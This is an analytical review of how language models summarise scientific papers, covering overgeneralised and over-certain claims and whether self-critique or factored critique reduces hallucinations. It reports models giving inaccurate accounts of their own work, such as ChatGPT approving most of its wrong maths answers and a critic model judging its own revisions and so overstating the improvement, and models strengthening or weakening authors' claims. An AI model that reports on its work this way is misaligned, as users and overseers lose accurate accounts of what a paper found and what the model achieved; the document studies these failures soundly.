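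Fields also differ in how strongly authors word their claims. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) used an open OpenAI model to rate the strength of claims in articles from a range of journals. Claims were weakest in the humanities and social sciences and strongest in the formal sciences. Results from a test on one field's papers may therefore be a poor guide to results in another field.

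Peters and Chin-Yee anticipate part of this objection. They accept that generics are sometimes justified and can make science easier to follow, but they reply that a user who asks for a summary wants to know what the paper claims, and that its authors may have avoided broader wording because their evidence was too weak. They add that hedges such as "suggests" or "may" don't solve the problem, because the claim still covers people outside the study. This reply is convincing for the dulaglutide example, but less so where the only change is from "was" to "is", unless readers interpret the two differently.

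### How people and models read generics

Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, tested whether models state findings more broadly than a paper's authors did. They showed 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine to 192 laypeople (defined as having at most an undergraduate degree) and 240 people with higher degrees. Each conclusion appeared as a generic ("statins reduce…"), in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might". Participants rated on five-point scales how widely each conclusion applied and how credible it was. The researchers also collected 50 sets of ratings each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

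Across all the groups, readers rated past-tense claims as applying slightly less widely than generics, by 0.36 points out of five, and hedged claims by 0.30 points. They also found past-tense claims slightly more credible than generics, so a cautious summary need not be less persuasive.

Specialists read generic claims more narrowly than laypeople did, by 0.32 points for psychologists and 0.48 for biomedical researchers. A summary that repeats a paper's generic claim word for word can therefore still mislead lay readers, because the scientist who wrote it may have meant something narrower than they will understand. Laypeople also read past-tense claims more broadly than the specialists did, so asking a chatbot to use the past tense should help, but probably less than hoped.

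Both models rated generics as much more credible than laypeople did. They also rated them as applying more widely, ChatGPT-5 by 0.25 points and DeepSeek by 0.53. Peters and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why models write so many generics, but their other results give mixed support. When they asked how best to report a significant, medium-sized effect, 64% of the people who expressed a preference chose "this study suggests" and 6% chose the generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time and DeepSeek only 4%, although DeepSeek's scope ratings for generics were the highest of all. How a model rates a sentence is evidently a poor guide to whether it will write one like it.

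DeepSeek's justifications for its high ratings often cited related findings or scientific consensus. Peters and colleagues accept that such a rating may sometimes be right, since a model's training data covers far more of the literature than any one person has read. A summary written on that basis could be factually correct but unfaithful to the paper, because it would present what the field believes as what the paper found.

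### Scoring a claim against the evidence

A better test would compare the wording of a claim with the results behind it. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) does this for authors' own claims. Eight open models were given 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 machine-learning papers and picked out the relevant evidence from the rest of each paper, including tables and figures where a model could read images. The models then scored each claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated), with and without the peer reviewers' comments.

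In one example, James and colleagues wrote several versions of a claim from a paper about how a language model's internal representations of sentences move during training, keeping the evidence the same. A version that began "We formally prove" scored 0.85, because the paper had only experiments and no proof. One that began "Our observations suggest" scored 0.1. A version reporting that the representations are "directed towards the origin during training" scored 0.2 even though it is in the present tense, so tense alone does not produce a high score here.

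The scores are rough. Two researchers with doctoral-level expertise rated 30 claims, and the agreement between their ratings and the models' was 0.62, where 1 is perfect. James and colleagues then tested whether other models could reproduce the scores. The best models without special training, including GPT-5-mini, reached 0.49 on a measure where 1 is complete agreement. A small Qwen model rose from 0.32 to 0.58 after training on the task. This shows that the task can be learned, but it doesn't show that the scores are right, because the scores used for training came from other models.

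RIGOURATE has not been applied to summaries, but it could be used to score the authors' claim and the summary's version against the same evidence. The difference between the scores would measure the overstatement the model added. This would distinguish a harmless change of tense from a summary that drops the dose and the trial length. It would also show when a summary faithfully repeats the authors' own exaggeration.

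Authors' own wording may be changing. *SciZoom* (2026), a collection of machine-learning papers from before and after the spread of language models, found that hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" fell by 22.8% in abstracts, while assertive words such as "prove" and "show" hardly changed. It attributes the drop to models used as writing aids removing the hedges, though the counts can't prove this. If models do remove hedges, comparing a summary with the abstract would miss any exaggeration that a model had already added to the abstract.

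### Later models

No published study appears to have repeated Peters and Chin-Yee's test on models released after early 2025. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, but it measures certainty rather than breadth. For example, "the drug helps patients" is more certain than "the drug may help patients", but no broader.

Belem and colleagues had five models, including small versions of GPT-5.4, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3.1, summarise 500 abstracts. The models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims that the judge could match to the source, and raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. The researchers call these results initial evidence because they had validated their judge against human ratings only for single sentences.

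They tested larger models on a different task, rewriting single findings as news. Gemini 3.5 Flash raised the certainty of 50% of the findings and lowered it for 20%. Claude Opus 4.7 raised it for 32% and lowered it for 24%. GPT-5.4 lowered certainty more often than it raised it, at 31% and 15%. So not all newer models are biased towards stronger claims, at least in this task.

Two of the 2025 remedies also gave different results. Setting the temperature to 0 made all five models change certainty more often, mostly by adding it. Instructions to preserve the meaning and not to hallucinate reduced both increases and decreases in certainty instead of backfiring. When Belem and colleagues added an instruction to preserve certainty, the share of news rewrites with a change in certainty fell from 64% to 42%, and the remaining changes were about evenly split between stronger and weaker claims. The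 same settings may affect scope and certainty differently, but neither using temperature 0 nor avoiding accuracy prompts now looks like safe general advice.

The most recent models may instead understate a paper's findings. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had twelve models revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. When asked to make a paragraph hold up under peer review, GPT-6 Astra weakened or narrowed 38% of the authors' claims and retracted another 8%. Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or narrowed 12% and retracted almost none. Asking the models only to polish the paragraph had no such effect. But when asked for a scientifically accurate paragraph, GPT-6 Astra added about 80% as many unsupported qualifications as it had for peer review.

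This suggests that a request for accuracy can now lead a model to make narrower claims, whereas in 2025 it seemed to produce broader ones. It doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra's summaries are too cautious, because revising a paragraph is a different task from summarising a paper. Two doctoral students checked the revisions against the full papers and found that most of the retractions corrected real overstatements, but most of the added qualifications were redundant. Even a justified retraction would be a problem in a summary if the model presented it as the authors' view, because the reader would no longer know what the paper had claimed.

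## Does asking a model to criticise its own whole summary reduce hallucinations?

The simplest way to have a model check its own summary is to ask for a single piece of feedback on the whole summary (a free-form critique), and then for a revised summary. This takes two more prompts and no extra training or second model. When George and Stuhlmüller tried it on GPT-4's summaries of papers in 2023, the number of detected hallucinations rose by more than a third. Results from newer models are sometimes better, but they give little reason to expect a large improvement.

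Self-critique could reduce hallucinations if checking a summary is easier than writing one. A model writes a summary word by word, and the words already written limit what can follow. Once it has written "Propper (2002) found that", it almost has to end the sentence with a finding, even if the abstract gives none. When the model criticises the summary, the sentence is already finished, and the model only has to compare it with the abstract.

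### Self-Refine

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known version of the method. The same model writes the draft, the feedback and the revision, with a separate prompt for each. The feedback prompt contains examples of feedback that identify what to change and propose a change, such as replacing a slow loop in a program with a formula. The model then criticises the new version, with the earlier drafts and feedback still in its context. The process ends when the feedback indicates no more changes are needed, or after four rounds.

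Madaan and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on seven tasks, including dialogue, acronyms and computer code but not summarisation. They report an average improvement of about 20 percentage points, though this average mixes different kinds of score. For example, GPT-4's dialogue scores, 25.4 before revision and 74.6 after, are the percentages of direct comparisons that the first draft and the revision won, so they measure how often the revision won but not how much better it was.

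On maths problems, accuracy barely improved. GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1% and ChatGPT from 74.8% to 75.0%. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of its answers, although a quarter of them were wrong, so it must have approved at least three-quarters of its wrong answers. Madaan and colleagues found gains of more than five points when an outside source told the model which answers were wrong. The models could often correct mistakes that were pointed out to them, but they rarely found mistakes on their own. Hallucinations in summaries seem more like these maths errors than like dull dialogue, because an unsupported sentence can still read well.

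### The 2023 test on summaries of papers

George and Stuhlmüller gave GPT-4 the papers and its summary of them, and asked it for feedback only on factual accuracy. GPT-4 then revised the summary. The average number of detected hallucinations per summary rose 37%, from 1.55 to 2.13.

Both figures are reported rates. The 1.55 matches the rate in the study's appendix for unrevised summaries judged by GPT-4, so GPT-4 apparently wrote, criticised, revised and judged the summaries. If the test covered all 200 summaries and the flags were independent, chance could produce a difference of about 0.27, less than half the actual 0.58. False alarms are a more serious possibility. About 66% of GPT-4's flags were correct in the manual check. If that share fell to 48% for the revised summaries, the true number of hallucinations would not have changed.

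The critique prompt demanded "VERY harsh long and detailed" feedback and did not offer the option of finding nothing wrong. Even the 30.5% of first drafts in which GPT-4, as the judge, had found no unsupported claims received a harsh critique and a rewrite. The revision prompt presented the feedback as the user's own and asked GPT-4 to incorporate all of it, without mentioning that it could reject bad objections.

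The critique could have done harm if GPT-4 misread an abstract, objected to a correct sentence and replaced it with a wrong one. Being told to be harsh may have made this more likely by pushing GPT-4 to find faults that weren't there. Or the critique may hardly have mattered, and the errors may have come from the compulsory rewrites, each of which was another chance to make a mistake.

The revised summaries may also have been longer. Suppose a first draft had ten cited sentences, 15.5% of which were flagged. If the revision had about 13.7 cited sentences and the same share were flagged, the number of flagged sentences would rise from 1.55 to 2.13, even though the average sentence was no less reliable. George and Stuhlmüller don't give the lengths, so added text could explain none, some or all of the increase.

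Several of these causes can work together. In the invented abstract, for example, Okafor reports that pupils slept about 20 minutes longer after their school moved its first lesson. A summary that reports only this is faithful, but a harsh critic might still complain that it omits how Okafor measured sleep. If the abstract omits this too, the model can satisfy the critic only by guessing. It might hallucinate that the pupils kept sleep diaries.

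GPT-4 may still have corrected some errors despite the net increase. If it removed half of the original 1.55 flagged claims, it must have added about 1.36 new ones to reach 2.13. If it removed none, it added only 0.58. Counting how many of the original flags survived revision would have shown whether GPT-4 failed to correct errors or corrected some but introduced more.

A few more conditions would have separated the other explanations, such as a neutral prompt that lets the critic approve the summary, or a request for a rewrite with no critique. Madaan and colleagues ran the second kind of comparison. When the task was to reverse the sentiment of a text, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. When the task was to make code faster, the scores were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8, so most of the final score didn't depend on the feedback.

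The instruction to incorporate every piece of feedback can't have caused the increase by itself. George and Stuhlmüller used almost the same revision instructions with factored critique, which checks each claim separately, and the number of flags fell. The instruction could still make summaries worse when the feedback is long and partly wrong.

### Self-correction without a source

George and Stuhlmüller compare their result with *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), published a month earlier. In that study, models answered questions, reviewed their answers and tried again. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. All four models are long out of date.

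| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, maths | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-3.5, maths | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, maths | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama 2, maths | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

Earlier researchers had reported gains from self-criticism on the same kinds of test. Huang and colleagues found that those researchers had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. With this method, GPT-4's maths score rose to 97.5%, but the score couldn't have fallen, because revision stopped once an answer was right. When the correct answers weren't used this way, GPT-3.5 changed more maths answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

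The wording of the review prompt may matter too. The maths prompt for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 asked the model to "find problems with your answer", which assumes that there are some. Huang and colleagues tried three more neutral wordings on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2. When they asked GPT-4 Turbo to verify its answer and explain, its maths score fell only from 91.5% to 91.0%. After one review with this wording, Llama 2 scored 58.0% in maths, compared with 43.5% when asked to report serious problems. On everyday knowledge, though, it did worse with the "verify" wording, scoring 24.0% compared with 37.5%. A more neutral prompt might have helped GPT-4 with its summaries, but these results don't establish that it would.

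Huang and colleagues also found that one of the gains reported for Self-Refine was largely due to an unclear first prompt. The task was to write sentences using 20 to 30 given concepts, and self-critique raised ChatGPT's coverage of them from 44% to 67%. But the first prompt had not made clear that the model had to use every concept. When Huang and colleagues added that requirement, a newer version of the model covered 81.8% of the concepts at the first attempt, and self-critique then lowered the figure to 75.1%.

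The 2023 test on summaries had the same imbalance. GPT-4's summary prompt called for citations and engaging language, but the requirement to include only what the abstracts support first appeared in the critique prompt. The revision therefore had an advantage over the first draft, but it still had more flags.

A summary should be easier for a model to check than a maths answer, because the model can compare each claim with the paper's text. Checking a maths answer means redoing much of the reasoning, with nothing to compare the result with. Huang and colleagues limit their conclusion to reasoning, and accept that self-correction may work on tasks where a model can judge its own output well. According to *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods that improve models through written feedback, a model's own feedback can't identify missing information when an error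 comes from a gap in its knowledge. That limit shouldn't apply when the user has supplied the paper.

But the model also had the paper when it wrote the summary. The survey's main concern is that self-critique is circular, since it works less well when the critic tends to miss the same errors as the writer. If GPT-4 mistook the aim of Propper's study for its result while writing, it could make the same mistake while checking. Critiquing the whole summary also loses some of the benefit of checking, because the model has to compare every sentence with eight abstracts in one response.

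### Newer models

Self-correction has improved since 2023, at least in mathematics. *RefineBench* (2025) reports a test of 34 models that were then at or near the frontier. Claude Sonnet 4 corrected its answers to problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. On the benchmark's own checklist-scored tasks, the same model improved by only 0.8% over five turns when nobody told it what was missing. Most of the other models made no substantial progress either. Reasoning models usually did better than ordinary ones, but still gained very little. Newer models have since overtaken these, and a checklist score isn't a hallucination rate, so the result is only indirect evidence about summaries by the models of late 2026.

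Some apparent self-correction only repairs the format of an answer. In an exploratory test reported in *The Calibration Floor* (2026), a large model called Hy3 scored 27.5 percentage points higher on a multiple-choice exam after reviewing its answers. Yet whenever the scoring program could read both the first and the second answer, their content was the same. The first answers had probably often run out of space before stating a choice in the required form. Hallucination counts could shift for similar reasons. For example, the 2023 judge checked only sentences with citations, so it would have checked more sentences if a revision had added citations to them.

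*Toward Epistemic Stability* (Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like a much stronger result. It tested ways to make GPT-5 more reliable at Trane Technologies, a heating and cooling company. In one method, the model writes a draft, names exactly three inaccuracies or missed requirements, and revises the draft to address them. Requiring three prevents the model from approving its own work without looking for faults, as ChatGPT had done in maths. The judge rated the revision better than the draft in all ten trials.

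All ten trials used the same prompt, which asked for a project plan for a system to collect sensor data, so there was no source text to be faithful to. GPT-5 was also the judge, and could have favoured revisions for their length or style. An earlier method, in which the model kept writing new drafts until two were similar, had won 75 of 100 trials. A method with a true success rate of 75% would win all ten trials about 6% of the time, so the advantage over simple repetition is also uncertain. Freeman and colleagues treat the result as provisional and acknowledge that the three flaws may be matters of style.

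The fixed number of objections would be a poor fit for summaries of papers. A faithful summary would still receive three objections, as in the 2023 test, and a summary with five unsupported claims might keep two of them. Making approval impossible does stop a critic from approving everything, but a good critic needs to be able to approve a summary as well as object to it.

### A test that included scientific papers

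In *LLM-ReSum*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a model score a summary from 1 to 5 for clarity, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and explain each score in a sentence or two. If every score is at least 4, the program accepts the summary unchanged. Otherwise, the model uses the explanations to revise it, for up to three rounds, and the program keeps the version whose lowest score is highest.

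The test material included papers from the preprint site arXiv and from PubMed, as well as news and patents. The figures below are average accuracy scores for the summaries of papers. "Poor" summaries are those that initially scored below 4.

| Papers | All summaries, before and after | Poor summaries, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 4.72, 4.72 | 4.00, 4.50 |
| PubMed | 4.59, 4.59 | 3.00, 4.00 |

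The headline result, an improvement of up to 33% in the accuracy of poor summaries, comes partly from the PubMed row. Nguyen and colleagues don't state how many summaries were poor, but their averages suggest there were very few. Across all four qualities, every average for the poor arXiv summaries is a whole or half number, and every average for the poor PubMed summaries is a whole number or a multiple of a third. If each summary received whole-number scores, two arXiv summaries and three PubMed summaries would produce this pattern. The tiny overall changes also suggest this. If three PubMed summaries out of a thousand each gained a point for accuracy, the overall average would rise by 0.07%, which rounds to the 0.1% that Nguyen and colleagues report.

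The arXiv result is weak evidence about hallucinations because those summaries already averaged 4 for accuracy. Their low score was for clarity, which rose from 3.00 to 4.50.

The scoring also favours the method. The loop continues until the evaluating model gives scores of at least 4, so the final summaries are almost certain to score higher on that kind of evaluation. The higher scores would be more convincing if the evaluators were reliable on papers. Nguyen and colleagues compared scores from several small open models with people's ratings of accuracy on arXiv papers, and the best combination of models reached a correlation of only 0.40. An older program that checks whether one text follows from another reached 0.70.

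In a blind comparison of 90 pairs of summaries, 30 of which came from papers, people preferred the revised summary 89% of the time for overall quality and 97% for coverage, but 62% for accuracy and 46% for clarity. They seem to have preferred the revisions mainly because they included more of the source. Nguyen and colleagues don't give separate results for papers, and they describe the evaluators as three graduate students in one place and as 29 people in another.

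These preferences are hard to reconcile with the scores. If nearly all summaries scored at least 4, the loop would have left nearly all of them unchanged, and people could not have preferred the revised version's coverage 97% of the time. The summaries in the human test must have been revised more than the scores imply, perhaps because the researchers required it. If so, the results come from two different procedures, and the human preferences can't confirm that selective revision works.

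Revising a summary only when there is a reason to still makes sense, and two projects on clinical text use a separate detector to identify that reason. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) describes a loop that revises the summary until the detector finds no more hallucinations or a revision limit is reached. *AgenticSum* (2026) reports that hallucinations in summaries by small and mid-sized models were less severe after detection and targeted revision, though some errors remained, such as subtle omissions. Neither system relies on a general critique of the whole summary, so their results can't be credited to that method.

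### Changing the first prompt instead

If clear instructions account for much of the apparent benefit of self-critique, improving the first prompt might be simpler. Jaaouine and King tried this in December 2025 with the abstracts of eight papers on yeast biotechnology. Six open models summarised each abstract using each of seven prompts, none of which involved a critique, and produced 336 summaries.

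Apart from the one-word prompt "Summarise", two prompts asked for a concise abstract, one with set sections and one without. The remaining four used the one-word prompt and repeated one or two sentences from the abstract at the end. For two of these, a program picked the sentences closest in meaning to "result", "method" and "conclusion". For the other two, it picked at random from the remaining sentences.

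Jaaouine and King scored each summary with six measures of its similarity to the abstract, some based on shared words and others on closeness of meaning. The average score was 0.545 for the simplest prompt, 0.632 when the prompt repeated two key sentences, and 0.680 when it repeated two random ones. Asking for a concise abstract without set sections gave 0.505 and significantly lowered the scores for closeness of meaning. A more explicit instruction did not reliably help, as with requests for accuracy in the 2025 study of overgeneralisation.

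The higher scores from repeating random sentences do not show that repetition prevents hallucinations. A more likely explanation is that it led the models to copy more of the abstract or write longer summaries, either of which can raise the scores. If repetition had worked by emphasising important findings, repeating the key sentences should have helped more than repeating random ones. But repeating two random sentences made summaries more similar even to the key sentences (0.502) than repeating the key sentences themselves did (0.411).

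Similarity is a poor measure of faithfulness because a small change in wording can reverse a finding. Suppose an abstract states that "pupils slept about 20 minutes longer after the change". A summary that replaces "longer" with "less" shares eight of the nine words but is false. "Starting lessons later gave students roughly a third of an hour more sleep" is a fair paraphrase but shares none of them. Measures based on meaning would score the paraphrase higher, but a sentence on the right subject with the wrong result can still score well on them.

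A concise summary can also score lower even if every statement in it is supported, because it leaves out more of the abstract. This may be the only reason Jaaouine and King's prompt for a concise summary scored lower. They did not have people check the summaries, so any of the seven prompts could have produced the fewest unsupported claims.

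## Does criticising one claim at a time work better?

George and Stuhlmüller had more success with factored critique, in which a model checks each sentence of a summary separately and gives feedback only on the sentences it finds unsupported. After revision, the number of detected hallucinations fell for all four models. But the size of the fall depends heavily on the judge, and ChatGPT's summaries hardly improved on average when the judge was not the model that had written the critiques.

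### How factored critique works

The critic, the model that writes the feedback, checks each sentence separately using only the cited papers, like the judge in George and Stuhlmüller's measurement. It writes a critique of each sentence and proposes a corrected version of any it rejects.

The program discards the critiques of supported sentences and combines the rest into one piece of feedback. The model that wrote the summary must then address every point and change nothing else. If the critic finds nothing wrong, the summary stays unchanged. George and Stuhlmüller explain in their post on Elicit's website that this rule prevents the model from "correcting" true statements.

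A summary of the two invented abstracts about sleep and school might accurately report Okafor's finding that pupils slept about 20 minutes longer, then state that "Lindqvist (2020) found that afternoon naps raise marks". The critic checks each sentence separately against the relevant abstract. It accepts the first but rejects the second, because Lindqvist's abstract mentions a test of naps but gives no result. The feedback therefore covers only the second sentence. The writer might change "found that" to "tested whether", and the sentence about Okafor should stay as it was.

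The revision prompt includes the critiques but apparently not the critic's corrected sentences, so the writer has to generate its own corrections. The program doesn't check the revised summary before returning it, so it won't catch any errors the revision introduces.

The critic also never receives sentences without citations. George and Stuhlmüller's summaries had few of these, but longer reviews can have many. *SciRAG* (2025) describes a system that finds papers and writes an answer from them. Three models separately checked the uncited sentences in 100 of its answers and judged 5.3% to 6.6% of those sentences unsupported by the retrieved text.

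Criticising one claim at a time can also miss support cited in a neighbouring sentence. *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), a test of systems that write literature reviews, counts a sentence as supported if a reference in that sentence or an adjacent one backs it. Widening the range to as many as five sentences on either side raised the share of sentences counted as supported for every system. A critic that sees only a sentence's own citations would reject some of these sentences, although they may need only an extra citation.

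### Rates after revision

The adjusted rates below are two-thirds of the judge's counts, to allow for false alarms. The last column is unadjusted.

| Model | Adjusted rate before revision | Adjusted rate after revision | Reduction | Summaries with at least one flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.62 | 0.49 | 21% | 54% → 42% |
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 45% | 63% → 40% |
| Claude 2 | 1.55 | 0.95 | 39% | 83% → 71.5% |
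| Claude Instant | 1.57 | 1.24 | 21% | 87% → 81.5% |

The post on Elicit's website gives an average reduction of 35% for the first three models. Including Claude Instant lowers the average to 31%. GPT-4's starting rate also contains the averaging error, and the appendix figures imply that its reduction was 42%, not 45%.

GPT-4's summaries averaged 1.55 flags each before critique, 0.51 after factored critique and 2.13 after free-form critique. GPT-4 wrote, critiqued and judged the summaries in both tests. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but checking sentences separately may not be the only cause. Factored critique also let GPT-4 approve sentences, an option the free-form prompt lacked.

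### When the critic is also the judge

The critic and the judge apparently use the same prompt. If they are also the same model, the writer revises exactly the sentences that model flagged, and the same model then checks the revisions. The number of sentences it flags will almost certainly fall, even if some of the original flags were wrong.

The appendix lets readers separate the two roles for ChatGPT and GPT-4. The table shows the average number of flags per summary before and after revision, without the two-thirds adjustment.

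| Writer | Critic | Critic is also the judge | Other model is the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 1.55 → 0.51 (−67%) | not tested |
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 0.84 → 0.37 (−56%) | 1.55 → 1.19 (−23%) |
| ChatGPT | GPT-4 | 0.89 → 0.45 (−49%) | 0.97 → 0.85 (−12%) |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 0.97 → 0.66 (−32%) | 0.89 → 0.98 (+10%) |

In every row with two results, the improvement was much larger when measured by the critic than by the other model. With 200 summaries per result, and assuming the flags are independent, all four falls in the third column are too large to be chance. In the last column, only one of the three changes is too large to be chance, the fall from 1.55 to 1.19. Even in that case, the share of summaries with at least one flag fell only slightly, from 69.5% to 67%.

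ChatGPT's published 21% reduction in flags is the average of two very different results. Its summaries averaged 0.93 flags before revision. After revision, they averaged 0.56 when the critic was also the judge, a 40% fall, and 0.92 when it wasn't, which is almost no change.

The bottom right result is the only one in which a model criticised its own summaries and a different model judged them. Flags rose from 0.89 to 0.98 per summary, or 18 more across 200 summaries. Chance could move the difference by about 0.19 either way, so the result doesn't show that self-critique made ChatGPT's summaries worse. But it does make a large improvement unlikely, because a fall in flags of more than about 11% would lie outside that range.

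The matching test for GPT-4 is missing, so no other model has checked its largest reduction, 67%. GPT-4's headline rate after revision is an average of only three results, two of which come from a critic judging the effect of its own critiques.

The Claude results are harder to interpret because George and Stuhlmüller don't state which model wrote the critiques. If each Claude model criticised its own summaries, the reductions of 39% and 21% would be good evidence for self-critique, because a different model, ChatGPT, judged the results. If ChatGPT wrote the critiques, the reductions have the same problem as the third column above.

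### Biased judge or weak judge?

One explanation for the pattern is that removing whatever a judge model flags lowers its hallucination count, even if the flagged text was accurate. Suppose GPT-4 wrongly flags an accurate sentence and the writer rewords it until GPT-4 no longer flags it. GPT-4 would then count one hallucination fewer. If ChatGPT had never flagged the original sentence, its count wouldn't change.

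Another explanation is that the weaker model misses real repairs. GPT-4 may have corrected subtle errors that ChatGPT had never flagged, and those corrections would not lower ChatGPT's error count. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) gives this explanation some support. It compared answers a model had revised using a user's feedback with answers revised without it, in synthetic cases where the feedback should have helped. When the small model Qwen3-8B had written the answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the version with feedback in 80.8% of cases, but Qwen3-8B itself did so in only 67.6%.

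A difference in ability between the two models could also explain why GPT-4 found little improvement after ChatGPT's critiques. If ChatGPT missed most of the errors that GPT-4 could detect, those errors would remain in the revision GPT-4 judged.

But ChatGPT's weakness at noticing repairs can't explain everything. On ChatGPT's summaries, ChatGPT counted 0.66 flags after its own critiques and 0.85 after GPT-4's, while GPT-4 counted 0.98 after ChatGPT's critiques and 0.45 after its own. If ChatGPT were only bad at noticing repairs, it should have counted fewer flags after GPT-4's better critiques. Each judge counted fewer flags after its own critiques, so at least part of the apparent improvement must come from using the same model as both critic and judge.

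This affects one of the Elicit post's practical conclusions, that stronger models write better critiques but weaker ones can write and revise the summaries. GPT-4's verdicts strongly support this conclusion, but ChatGPT's contradict it. Averaging the two is fairer, because each critic is then judged once by itself and once by the other model. Averaged across both judges, ChatGPT's summaries had 0.65 flags after GPT-4's critiques and 0.82 after ChatGPT's own. GPT-4 seems to have been the better critic, but its critiques lowered the average count by 30%, compared with 49% when GPT-4 was the only judge.

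There is also reason to think that GPT-4 corrected some real errors in its own summaries. If about two-thirds of its 1.55 flags were correct, as in the manual audit, about 1.03 were real errors and 0.52 were false alarms. The number of flags fell by 1.04, so even if every false alarm disappeared, the other half of the fall must have come from real errors. The number of real errors would then have fallen by at least half, unless the revisions introduced errors that GPT-4 couldn't detect. A second judge could have tested for that.

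### Why two-thirds is the wrong adjustment for a change

Multiplying the rates before and after revision by two-thirds leaves the percentage reduction unchanged, so the adjustment does not correct the measured improvement. The adjustment would be right only if the judge's precision were the same before and after revision.

The share of the judge's flags that are correct will probably change after revision. Suppose 10 of 100 claims are unsupported, and the judge flags all 10 along with 5 supported claims. Two-thirds of its 15 flags are correct, so multiplying the number of flags by two-thirds gives the true number of errors. If revision corrects half of the real errors and the 5 false alarms remain, only half of the judge's 10 flags are correct, and multiplying by two-thirds overestimates the number of errors.

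If the judge is independent of the critic, its false-alarm rate should stay the same. It wrongly flagged five of the 90 supported claims before, or 5.6%. With 95 supported claims now, it should wrongly flag about 5.3, for a total of 10.3 flags including the five correct ones. Multiplying that total by two-thirds gives an adjusted count of 6.9 errors, although only five remain. The adjusted rate therefore falls by 31%, while the true rate falls by 50%.

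If the critic is also the judge, the measurement can instead overstate the improvement. The critic may accept all five of the accurate sentences it had flagged once the writer has reworded them, and they would then be counted as corrected errors. The table compares these cases, along with one in which the revision corrects no real errors.

| Case | Real errors | False alarms | Flags | Adjusted number |
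|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 10 | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| Half the errors corrected, independent judge | 5 | 5.3 | 10.3 | 6.9 |
| Half the errors corrected, critic as judge | 5 | 0 | 5 | 3.3 |
| No errors corrected, critic as judge | 10 | 0 | 10 | 6.7 |

In the last case, the adjusted number falls by a third without any improvement in the summary. That is as large as the average reduction George and Stuhlmüller reported, so rewording could produce a reduction of that size, though their improvement may still have been real.

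The formula based on sensitivity and specificity gives the correct answer of 5 for the independent judge, because the judge's error rates haven't changed. The formula would fail for a critic judging its own revisions, because revision changes the critic's false-alarm rate. Having people label a sample of sentences from the revised summaries too solves this problem.

### Chain-of-Verification

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) described a similar method a few weeks before the Elicit study. George and Stuhlmüller call it effectively the same as theirs, but it differs in two important ways. The model answers from memory, without a source text, so the tests measure factuality, not faithfulness. In the better versions, the model also answers its check questions without seeing the draft.

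In this method, a model writes a draft, writes questions to check its facts, answers them, and then writes a final version using the answers. For example, when asked for politicians born in New York, a model might list Hillary Clinton. It then writes the question "Where was Hillary Clinton born?", answers "Chicago", and drops her from the list.

Dhuliawala and colleagues tested several ways of answering the questions, all with Llama 65B, an open model that is now long out of date:

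- In the joint version, the model writes the questions and answers in one prompt, with the draft in view.
- In the two-step version, it answers all the questions in a second prompt that doesn't include the draft.
- In the factored version, it answers each question in a separate prompt, also without the draft.
- "Factor+revise" adds a prompt for each question in which the model compares its answer with the draft.

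They tested three of these on biographies. They scored the biographies with FactScore, a separate program that splits a text into facts and checks each one against retrieved documents, so the critic was not judging its own work. The last two columns are approximate because they multiply the average score by the average number of facts.

| Version | FactScore | Facts per biography | Supported facts | Unsupported facts |
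|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 55.9% | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Joint | 60.8% | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Factored | 63.7% | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factor+revise | 71.4% | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

The best version removed about half of the unsupported facts and few of the supported ones. Explicitly comparing each answer with the draft raised the score by 7.7 points, more than twice the gain from switching from the joint to the factored version.

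In the tests on lists, 17% of the names in the first drafts were correct on simple questions such as the one about politicians, compared with 29% for the joint version, 36% for the two-step version and 32% for the factored version. On a harder set of lists, the figures were 12%, 15%, 21% and 22%. Hiding the draft brought most of the improvement on the harder lists, while giving each question its own prompt added little or nothing on either set. Dhuliawala and colleagues explain that models tend to repeat their own hallucinations when the draft is included in the prompt.

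In factored critique, the critic sees the claim and answers yes or no to whether the abstracts support it. Dhuliawala and colleagues found that yes-or-no questions worked slightly worse than open ones in the factored version of their method (19% of names correct, compared with 22%). The test had only 55 lists, so the difference could be chance. They also found that ChatGPT tended to agree with a statement whether or not it was true.

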